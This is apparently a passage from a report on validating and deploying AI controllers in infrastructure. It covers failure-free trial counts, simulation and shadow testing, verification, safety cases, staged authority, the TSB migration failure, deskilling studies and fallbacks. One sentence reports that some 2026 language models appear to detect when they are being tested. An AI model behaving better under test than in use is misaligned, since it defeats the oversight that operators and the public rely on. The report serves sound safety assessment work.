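In a simulation, the AI's choices affect the simulated system, and engineers can burst a main, cut the power or freeze a sensor without harming anyone. An AI that makes 100 decisions a day takes 300 days to make 30,000 in real time, but would take about seven hours in a simulator running 1,000 times faster.

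The weak point of simulated testing is the simulator, which contains only the behaviour its designers thought to include. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work on software reliability, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say the main doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever judges the results. Nobody can check 30,000 pump decisions by hand, so another program has to decide which were right, and it may share the designers' mistakes.

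The third test, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, connects the real control computers to a simulated plant. It can reveal a command that arrives too late, a controller that rounds a number badly, or a restart that takes 40 seconds when the tank has only 30 to spare. It has to run in real time, so it is much slower than pure simulation, and it still won't reveal a sticking valve.

In shadow mode, the AI runs on live data while engineers record its outputs, which control nothing. This tests the AI under current conditions and on real sensor data, including its gaps and noise. Engineers can study each case in which the AI and the staff disagree. But because the AI's commands are never carried out, shadow mode, like replay, can't show how the water system would respond to them. It also can't show how staff will behave once they rely on the AI.

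None of the four tests lets the AI's choices affect a real plant, so the operator gets no direct evidence of those effects until after deployment.

### How many trials without a failure

Suppose an AI has the same probability p of failing each time it makes a decision, and that one decision doesn't affect another. The chance that it gets through n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An assessor wants n to be large enough that an unacceptable system would be unlikely to pass by luck. For confidence C, the chance of a lucky pass should be no more than 1 − C:

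(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence and small p, this is close to 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials at 95% confidence | Time at 100 decisions a day | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 46,000 |
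| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years | 460,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 82 years | 4.6 million |

Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a passing system's failure rate is below p can be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

A good system can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than a target of 1 in 10,000, it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. The assessor could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 trials. Deciding this after seeing the failure would raise the chance of passing a system that misses the target.

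The formula also shows what the operator of 20 generators, described earlier, could learn from its archive. To establish that a model wrongly flags no more than 0.45% of healthy machines each month, the operator needs about 665 monthly checks of healthy machines without a false alarm. Its ten years of records contain about 2,400 checks, which is enough. To establish that the model catches at least 90% of failures, the operator would need to see it catch 29 in a row, and at 1.2 failures a year, 29 failures would take about 24 years to occur. The archive contains 12 failures, and if the model caught them all, the operator could claim only that it catches at least 78%.

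### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from critical systems on civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand isn't absurd, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or 342,000 years on a single system.

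In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten such tests. The simplest is to test many copies at once. For a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 114 years before anyone could expect a failure.

Engineers could instead fix each fault as it appears and use the trend in reliability to predict further improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about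 a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, so a repaired system needs its own long run without failures.

Another option is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail together in a given hour is about one in 100 million for a system that runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be as high as about 1%. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. AI models from different suppliers may well share weaknesses too, especially if they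 were trained on similar data.

Very low failure rates are easier to test in systems that handle few inputs, which could help with infrastructure. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to the aircraft target would take about 1.3 years for a program that handles one input a day, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, it would take more than a million years. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because slower systems usually do more work on each input and somebody has to judge every answer. But for a waterworks with 100 decisions a day, fast simulation makes a failure rate of one in a million testable, at least within the simulator.

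Littlewood and Strigini describe the limit in another way. If an assessor has no prior reason to trust a system and has watched it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without failure, a system therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, and about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Readers have often thought the paper set a fixed limit for software, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied this, because what an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available.

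### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that trials are independent, that test conditions represent real use, and that the system stays the same. Ordinary software often violates these assumptions, and AI systems tend to violate them more severely.

A waterworks may make 100 pump decisions on a mild day, but they are nearly the same decision repeated. If each day amounts to one independent trial, 300 days provide 300 trials, and the operator can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10,000. The true number of independent trials is somewhere between 300 and 30,000 and is difficult to estimate.

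Language models pose a different testing problem because their answers to the same question can vary randomly. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question one time in 50, engineers who ask it only once during a replay will miss that answer 98% of the time. They would have to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Rare conditions matter more for learned models because training favours the common cases. Suppose hard frost accounts for 1% of a model's decisions, and the model fails on 1 in 100 of those and no others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In a winter when frost accounts for 10% of decisions, the rate rises to 1 in 1,000 with no change to the model. Gradual changes in the plant, such as new pipes or a new factory in the district, can have the same effect.

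*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all the conditions they have to work in. The report recommends measuring the error rate separately in each kind of situation, with a test team that is independent of the developers and collects its own data. This is a sound remedy, but it requires many more trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 situations takes 3,000 trials per situation, such as hard frost, and 60,000 in total.

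The National Academies also find that some assumptions can't be checked before deployment. A system that works in the open world must be able to detect inputs unlike those it was trained on. Engineers test this with novelties they held back from training, but the test works only if future novelties resemble the ones they thought of. The report draws many of its examples from driverless cars and cameras, where the possible inputs are almost endless. A forecasting model with a dozen numerical inputs is easier to test, but it can still receive a combination that nobody tested.

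Simulations have a similar limit. Littlewood and Strigini suggest cautiously assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the test is false. Under this rule, if the simulator misrepresents one situation in 1,000, no number of simulated runs can show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Updates violate the third assumption because, strictly speaking, a new version of the model starts again with no trials. The commercial language-model product described earlier had to change models about every 12 months. At that pace, a 300-day test would leave only about two months to use the version that passed. An operator that needs 300 days of evidence therefore needs a supplier that will keep the model unchanged for several years.

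Some 2026 language models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Assessors usually have some information about a system before they test it. They may know that engineers built it carefully, or that a similar one has worked well. They can use Bayesian statistics to express this information as starting probabilities and update them with the test results. But when a test produces no failures, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the starting ones, and an assessor can easily choose starting probabilities that are too favorable to the system.

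Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a conservative version of the method. The assessor states only what the evidence can defend, such as a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal, ε. The method then takes the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no worse than the required p is at least

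C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For driverless cars, the standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, the paper's method requires only 69 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% confident of this, it requires 476 million, more than the standard calculation.

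Applied to the waterworks, with a requirement of 1 failure in 10,000 decisions and a goal of 1 in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Failure-free decisions needed for 95% confidence | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 | 519 days |
| 50% | 29,700 | 297 days |
| 90% | 7,500 | 75 days |
| 95% | None | None |

An assessor who starts out 95% confident doesn't have to test at all, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how well the starting figure is justified. A supplier's track record is unlikely to be enough to justify it. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini gives a development method that has succeeded in all n of its projects a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next, if the assessor had no earlier opinion of the method. Reaching 90% takes eight successes. A success here means a system whose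 true failure rate is no more than one in a million decisions, and establishing that would take about 3 million decisions for each of the eight systems.

A simple safety device that contains no machine learning is a better source of confidence, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, because engineers can verify it by established methods. The independent limiter between the AI and the pumps is such a device.

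The same method lets an assessor count tests of an older version as partial evidence for a new one. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has already driven the 69 million miles when its software changes. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The old version needed fewer because the assessor began with a strong belief that it met the goal, while the belief that the new version is no worse is weaker. On the same assumptions, the waterworks would have to add about three weeks of trials after an update at 99% confidence and more than six months at 80%.

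Test evidence also loses value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has passed tests in autumn and winter and will now drive in the easier conditions of spring and summer. In its example, 1,000 earlier scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 new ones, even though the assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse. A waterworks that tests from April to September and faces its first winter in December can't claim that its new conditions are no worse.

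### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification avoids counting trials by proving that a system behaves correctly for every input in a given range. A tiny invented network shows how. It sets a pump's speed s, as a percentage of the maximum, from the depth d of the tank in metres and the demand q:

h = max(0, 3 − d), u = max(0, q − 2), s = 20h + 10u

The operator wants the pump to run at 40% or more whenever the tank holds a metre of water or less. For any depth from 0 to 1, h lies between 2 and 3, so 20h is at least 40. Since u can't be negative, s is also at least 40. This proves that the requirement holds for every depth in the range and every possible demand, whereas tests could check only some of them.

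Larger networks are difficult to verify because each "max" can be either zero or positive. If the input range allows both for k of them, a verification tool may have to examine up to 2^k cases separately, or more than a billion when k is 30. Tools avoid most of this work by calculating bounds that rule out many cases at once.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the state of these tools. Seven teams completed the competition, which had 16 regular sets of problems and nine additional ones. Each tool ran on a single rented cloud computer for at most six hours per set. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which is sensible when someone might rely on the proof. The methods are relevant to infrastructure, since the problems include a network that estimates how long machine parts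 will last and one that helps to plan power flows on a grid. But Kaulen and colleagues call the verification of neural networks an open problem, and the National Academies find that the methods do not scale to large, deep networks. One of the competing tools has a mode that handles large networks better, but that mode gives only probabilistic guarantees.

A language model that advises control-room staff is difficult to verify because of its size and because someone would have to define safe advice mathematically.

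A proof also covers only the network, not the plant around it. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about proofs in general, which apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings. Suppose the pump network receives its depth reading from the sensor that reports in feet. When the water in the tank is one metre deep, the sensor sends 3.3, h becomes zero, and at low demand the pump stays off. The tank runs dry even though the proof is still correct. Verification is therefore most useful for small controllers and limiters, combined with tests of everything that supplies their inputs.

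### Testing a stand-in

Some tests are too dangerous or expensive to run on the real system. Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose testing a similar but harmless system, the proxy. Their method has five phases:

1. Assess how critical the real system is.
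2. Find or build proxies that match it in physical environment, purpose, operational characteristics, algorithms and development techniques.
3. Run ordinary tasks on the proxies and the real system to check that they behave alike.
4. Write "misuse cases" for each proxy, such as a failed camera or a hacked algorithm, and rank them by risk.
5. Run the misuse cases on the proxies.

In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner and a robot weed killer serve as proxies for a driverless car because all three navigate and avoid obstacles. If the vacuum cleaner's sensor fails and it hits a chair, nobody is hurt, and the failure might reveal a flaw in an obstacle-avoidance program that the car also uses.

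This approach depends on showing that the systems are similar, as Laplante and colleagues acknowledge, and they say that matching the training data may sometimes be impossible. Their example casts doubt on the scoring, because it gives the vacuum cleaner the same score as the car for risk to people, 9 out of 9, and marks all three machines as having every possible mission, including attacking a target. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. The NIST paper proposes to adapt measures from other research without having tested them for this purpose.

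Testing on a proxy can still reveal faults. If a waterworks tries its pump controller on a small training rig and the controller fails when a sensor freezes, engineers learn that it might fail the same way in the real plant. They learn much less if the rig runs for a year without trouble, and they can't count those trials as trials of the real plant.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every claim. An operator can use a safety case to combine tests, proofs and past experience, none of which is sufficient alone.

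Suppose the waterworks wants to claim that a wrong command will overfill a tank no more than once in a million decisions. Testing that directly would take 82 years at 100 decisions a day. The safety case could split the claim in two, that the AI issues such a command no more than once in 1,000 decisions and that the limiter misses no more than one in 1,000 of those commands. Each part needs about 3,000 failure-free trials. Testing the AI would take 30 days in shadow mode, where its commands move no water but engineers can still recognise dangerous ones. Engineers could test the limiter much faster on a bench.

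The combined rate is the product of the two rates, one in a million, only if the failures are independent. If 1% of the AI's dangerous commands have a cause that also disables the limiter, such as a shared sensor, the combined rate is about 11 in a million. The safety case therefore also needs evidence that the failures are independent. Separate sensors and power supplies would help, as would bench tests using the kinds of command the AI gets wrong in simulation. Gathering this evidence is feasible at these modest rates, but Butler and Finelli show that it isn't at one in a billion.

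Littlewood and Strigini also recommend dividing the work this way, because it avoids requiring extreme reliability from complex software. They cite guidance for Britain's nuclear industry that told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any greater reliability had to come from separate safety equipment. They also report that by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of one in a billion per demand, 100 times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B some 20 years earlier.

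Safety cases, like feasibility studies, usually come from people who want approval, and a weak assumption can look as well supported as a measured result. Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers often combined different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. A reviewer can check each claim by asking which version of the system the evidence came from, what conditions it covered, and what result would have disproved the claim.

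A claim is also easier to support if it covers less time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might total only about 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type will make tens of millions. The tests can't support a claim about all of those flights, but they may support one about the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for a claim about the next six months of a larger fleet. The formula for a system that nobody has prior reason to trust gives a 91% chance that 300 days without a failure will be followed by another 30, but only an 8% chance that they will be followed by another ten years.

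## Going live in stages and keeping a working fallback

If tests can support only a claim about the next few months, an operator should at first give the AI only the authority that this evidence justifies, and add more as the evidence grows. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment. The AI has narrow permissions, and people approve its actions and can undo them. Starting small also keeps S low, because an AI that does little is easy to remove. Retiring the old system and its staff adds the most to S, and an operator can postpone that until long after the AI has begun to act.

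### Four levels of authority

After shadow mode, an AI can move up through four levels. The criteria in the table use invented numbers for the hypothetical waterworks, whose AI makes 100 decisions a day. A real operator should write down its own criteria before the AI starts work, when nobody has a reason to loosen them.

| Level | What the AI does | Move up when | Move down when |
|---|---|---|---|
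| 1. Advice only | Recommends pump settings, which staff enter themselves | 3,000 recommendations in a row include no dangerous one | It makes one dangerous recommendation (back to shadow mode) |
| 2. Action with approval | Prepares each command for a person to release | Staff have stopped 29 planted errors in a row, over at least three months | Staff release a planted error |
| 3. Action within narrow limits | Runs two of the twelve pumps alone while the water is 2 to 4 metres deep | The limiter has blocked none of 30,000 commands, winter included, and staff have taken over successfully in every drill | The limiter blocks two commands in a month, a drill fails, or the AI's errors exceed a set limit |
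| 4. Wider action | Runs all the pumps in ordinary conditions; staff handle bursts and floods | (Top level) | As for level 3, or the supplier changes the model |

Level 2 includes planted errors because real ones are too rare to keep people alert. If the AI prepares one bad command in 1,000 and five crews share the shifts, each crew sees a bad command about once every seven weeks, so releasing commands soon becomes a habit. Training may not prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI gave them a wrong answer, and in which bad advice misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI. A supervisor should therefore sometimes add a wrong command to the queue, with software to stop it from reaching the pumps. As with the generator model earlier, 29 catches in a row support a claim that the catch rate is at least 90%.

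Moving the AI down a stage should take less evidence than moving it up. Suppose the target is that no more than one in 10,000 commands needs blocking. An AI that just meets this target would break the two-in-a-month rule by chance about once in two years. One that is ten times worse would break it in its first month four times out of five. Catching the worse AI that quickly is worth an occasional unnecessary step down. The employee on duty should be able to order a step down alone at any hour, while a step up should need a signature from somebody outside the project.

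### TSB's single weekend

The British bank TSB replaced its core computer systems in April 2018, with no AI involved. It moved nearly everything to the new systems in one weekend and had no way to return to the old ones.

Lloyds Banking Group spun off TSB in 2014 but continued to run TSB's systems under a contract that TSB could have kept until July 2024. The Register (2019) reported that TSB was paying Lloyds £200 million a year for this and hoped to save about £160 million a year by leaving. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, and Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, began building a British version of Sabadell's banking platform.

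TSB's managers chose November 2017 for the move and planned backwards from that date, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks. TSB later acknowledged that it had based the date on "very little information". In September 2017 it accepted that it needed a new plan. Nine days later, before it had one, it told the public that it would move early in 2018. The work fell behind again, so TSB ran tests in parallel that it had meant to run in sequence. Tech Monitor reports that the bank lowered its performance target for internet banking after the system missed it.

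The most important omitted test was of the internet and mobile banking systems in both of the new platform's data centres, which were supposed to be identical and share the work. One centre already supported live services, so SABIS proposed testing only in the other. TSB's IT managers agreed informally and kept no record of the decision. They had considered the risk that a full test would disrupt live services, but not the risk of skipping it. The two centres turned out to have different settings, which was a main cause of the failure. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that the full test would probably have exposed the problem.

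TSB's board had weak evidence for going ahead. In a statement defending the decision, TSB (2019) listed nine successful rehearsals, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and services such as cash machines and mortgages that had already moved. But the pilot had about one user for every 3,250 customers. The services that moved early were simpler and relied on fewer suppliers, and some had suffered outages. Running two pumps through a mild spring is similarly weak evidence that an AI can run twelve in a frost.

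The data moved correctly, to the penny. Internet banking and the mobile app were both open by 6.45pm on Sunday 22 April. About 40 customers soon reported seeing other people's finances, and TSB closed both services at 7pm, then reopened them at 2am. On Monday customers tried to log in about 900,000 times, and only about a tenth of internet banking attempts succeeded. On the app, 48% of attempted payments failed, and on the website 59% did.

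Many customers telephoned instead. TSB had prepared for up to 50% more calls than usual, but demand roughly quadrupled, and a configuration fault cut line capacity to a quarter of what was planned. Callers who reached the queue waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Other customers went to branches, where the software was also crashing.

Online services were almost unusable until Thursday, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. Up to 1.9 million customers were unable to bank online, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The bank received 225,492 complaints. It had spent £417.3 million preparing for the move, and the aftermath cost another £330.2 million in 2018, about two years of the savings it had hoped for. TSB provisionally recovered £153 million of this from SABIS. In 2022 the two regulators fined the bank a total of £48.65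 million, after a discount for settling. The following year TSB's former chief information officer had to pay £81,620, under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023).

TSB hired the law firm Slaughter and May to review what went wrong. Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* quotes the firm's finding that migrating in a single move is the "fastest, cheapest and least complex" method, but that TSB had not thought enough about the risks. Nobody had presented the board with alternatives. IBM, which TSB called in to help, described a staged alternative from an earlier project at another institution. The engineers there ran several trial migrations and reversed them, then opened the new system to the project team, other staff, selected customers and new customers, and moved the existing customers last.

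TSB's problems were obvious within an hour, whereas an AI's mistakes can go unnoticed for months, so the case is little help with detecting AI errors. It is much more useful for understanding how an operator loses the ability to return to its previous system.

### Retiring the old system

The Lloyds platform still existed on that Monday, and TSB's contract for it could have run for six more years. But once the data had moved, going back was largely impossible. A waterworks could likewise keep its old pump controller and still be unable to fall back on it. If engineers stop sending it sensor readings, or nobody updates its settings when a new pipe opens, the controller will be out of date by the time anyone needs it.

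Before an operator retires the old system, it should have evidence of four things:

1. The AI has worked for a full year, peak demand included, at the level of authority it will keep.
2. Another fallback, which depends on neither the AI nor the old system, has carried the essential service in a drill.
3. That fallback can last for as long as a replacement for the AI would take to arrive.
4. Somebody has estimated S again without the old system, and the person responsible for the service has accepted the new figure.

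If all four hold, the remaining question is about money. Let M be the yearly cost of keeping the old system, q the chance that the operator will need to leave the AI within the year, and ΔS the amount that retirement would add to the switching cost. Keeping the old system for another year is worthwhile when

q × ΔS > M

Suppose the old pump controller costs £150,000 a year to maintain, and keeping it would save the operator £3 million if it had to stop using the AI. In the AI's first year, with a 10% chance of that happening, the expected saving is £300,000, so the operator should keep the controller. If a few good years bring the chance down to 4% a year, the expected saving falls to £120,000, which is less than the maintenance cost, and the operator can retire the controller.

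The staff should be the last part of the fallback to go, because a team that has found other jobs won't come back, whereas engineers can restart a controller that has been switched off for a year.

### What makes a fallback real

Shelby argues that human oversight counts as a fallback only if the people are there, can still do the work without the AI, and practise it often enough. TSB's telephone lines and branches failed even though their staff knew their jobs. The lines and branches lacked capacity and depended on the same new platform as the website, so a fault in the platform could disable all three ways to reach the bank.

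Fallback plans can easily omit staff capacity, though it is simple to calculate. Suppose the waterworks has twelve pumping stations. With the AI, three people on each shift can supervise all of them, but by hand each person can run only two. Manual operation then takes six people a shift, or 30 across five crews instead of 15. If the company keeps only 15, it can run six stations, and it should decide in advance which six. It also needs to know how long switching to manual operation takes. A crew that needs 90 minutes to reach a remote station will arrive too late if the tank there empties in an hour.

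A fallback also has to last until the main system is fixed. TSB's instructions for handling incidents covered the first 48 hours, and its practice exercises assumed that engineers would fix any problem within a few days, but many of the real problems took weeks. TSB told the regulators that it would not have gone ahead if it had thought an incident on this scale might happen. In effect, it had planned its fallback for the failures it expected. If replacing a faulty model would take six months, the manual crews need a six-month rota.

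In the first drill, the operator can switch one station to manual control on a quiet afternoon, with the AI in shadow mode and ready to take over again. Later drills should cover the whole service, at night and in winter, and some should come without warning. Suppliers have to take part too. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that TSB, SABIS and SABIS's own suppliers had no settled way of handling an incident together, and that a joint rehearsal could have revealed this.

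Twelve monthly drills without a failure support a claim of only 78% reliability, the same as 12 generator failures caught in a row. Staff should therefore record how long each takeover took and what nearly went wrong, since near misses are more informative than another pass.

### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) studied doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, 1,443 in total by 19 doctors. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth in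 the bowel that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop is large, about a fifth, but AI may not be the whole cause. Patients were not assigned at random, so if doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the examinations without it would have found fewer even with no loss of skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

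A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was 29.7% before the AI and 30.0% after its removal. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

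These results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also differed in timing, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would help a hospital more than a control room, where staff have to take over on the day the AI fails.

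In the Norwegian trial, working with the AI also did not teach less experienced doctors to match it. They found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with the AI, up from 31.9% before, but after it was removed their detection rate was not significantly higher than at the start.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Most could still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If control rooms are similar, an operator will remember how to open a valve but may be slow to work out which one to open. Drills should therefore require operators to diagnose an unexplained fault as well as switch to manual control.

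### Limits on wrong answers

British financial firms must set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can bear. Firms often express this in hours out of service. A model that has drifted never exceeds such a limit, because it keeps answering. Shelby proposes adding a limit on how wrong the answers may become before the firm treats the model as failed.

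The waterworks could set a weekly limit on missed demand forecasts, because it learns the true demand an hour later. Suppose 5% of its hourly forecasts are normally off by more than 10%, which gives about eight misses among the week's 168 forecasts. If the limit is 20, a model performing normally has less than a one in 2,000 chance of reaching it in a given week, while a model whose miss rate has tripled will reach it in the first week about nine times out of ten. Misses tend to cluster, for instance during a heatwave, so false alarms would be more common than this. Reaching the limit can trigger a mild response, such as moving the AI down to level 2 while engineers investigate.

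This method doesn't work when the operator learns the actual outcome late or never, as with a prediction that a bearing will fail. The operator can instead do a daily rerun of the fixed set of past cases from the configuration checks, which will reveal a change in the model. To notice a change in the plant, somebody has to monitor whether the incoming data still resemble the training data and check a sample of outputs by hand. Shelby concedes that all this is much harder for a model that a firm rents and can't inspect.

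### What the fallback costs

One objection to a standing manual team is that it uses up the savings that justified the AI. For the waterworks, the 15 extra people might cost £900,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of losing the AI for a week or more, and this would do £50 million of damage without a manual team and £10 million with one, the team prevents an average of £400,000 of damage a year. That is less than half its cost, so the objection is correct on these figures.

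It is much weaker against a reserve. The same 15 people could move to other jobs in the company, such as repairing leaks, and spend ten days a year practising in the control room. At about £270 a day each, this would cost roughly £41,000 a year. Even if the reserve were half as effective as a full-time team, it would prevent £200,000 of damage a year. Skills would probably fade faster than in a full-time team, and the company could use the drills to measure how much faster.

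Price (2026) argues for such reserves across whole sectors in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American states had to call programmers out of retirement because their unemployment benefit systems still ran on COBOL, a language few younger people had learned. A single company can't easily prevent this kind of shortage, because the supply of workers depends on whether people still train for the job.

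The other objection is that manual work can be less safe than the AI, in which case every drill does some harm. Breast screening provides good evidence of this. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two people read each scan, the standard method. AI support also cut the reading work by 44%. At those detection rates, a clinic that read 600 women's scans a year without AI to stay in practice would miss or delay nearly one cancer diagnosis a year.

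Scan readers can practise without that loss by recording their own judgement before they look at the AI's answer. The AI no longer saves time on those scans, but no patient goes without it, and the clinic gets a running measure of how well its staff would do alone. Control-room staff could do the same by writing down the pump setting they would choose before they see the recommendation.

Some tasks are too fast for people, however much they practice. If an AI balances electrical load within a fraction of a second, staff couldn't take over from it even on the day it goes live. The realistic fallback is simpler automation, such as a fixed rule that disconnects customers in a set order when the grid's frequency drops too far. It would waste more power and inconvenience more people than the AI, but it needs only a few people to test it and keep its settings up to date.

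## Keeping the model and supplier replaceable

How long a fallback has to last depends largely on whether the operator can test a new model quickly, still has its own data, and has already approved a second supplier. If the operator rents its model from a large AI company, this preparation is useful even when nothing goes wrong, because the company will probably retire the model within a year or two.

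### How long a rented model lasts

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, so requests to it fail once the supplier retires it. OpenAI publishes its minimum notice periods for retirements in its developer documentation, and Anthropic publishes its own in *Model deprecations*.

| Type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
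| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: notice on 10 November 2026, shutdown on 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | As little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: notice on 5 November 2026, shutdown on 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |

GPT-5 will have been available for about 16 months when it is retired, and Claude Opus 4.5 for less than 15. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older general models, without explaining why. A customer complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that OpenAI had not given the required notice.

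Anthropic also lists an earliest expected retirement date for each current model. It does not expect to retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, and that date is more useful for planning than the 60 days. But Amazon sets its own dates for Claude on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version it manages, so an operator has to check the schedule of the company it buys from.

These notice periods are short compared with the time testing takes. At 100 decisions a day, 60 days of shadow mode gives 6,000 decisions, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 at 95% confidence. Six months gives about 18,000, enough to rule out 1 in 6,000. An operator that needs to rule out 1 in 10,000 has to watch the new model for 300 days, so it must start well before the notice arrives. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running, but an operator that depends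 on this should have it in the contract from the start.

### Five measures and what they cost

An operator can put a common interface, a layer of its own software, between its applications and the model. At the hypothetical waterworks, an application sends the layer a request for tomorrow's demand in one district, and the layer translates it into the form the current model needs. To change models, engineers rewrite the translation instead of every application. Shelby recommends such layers to financial firms. The layers also record which applications use the model, information the Pentagon had to gather after it had ordered Claude's removal.

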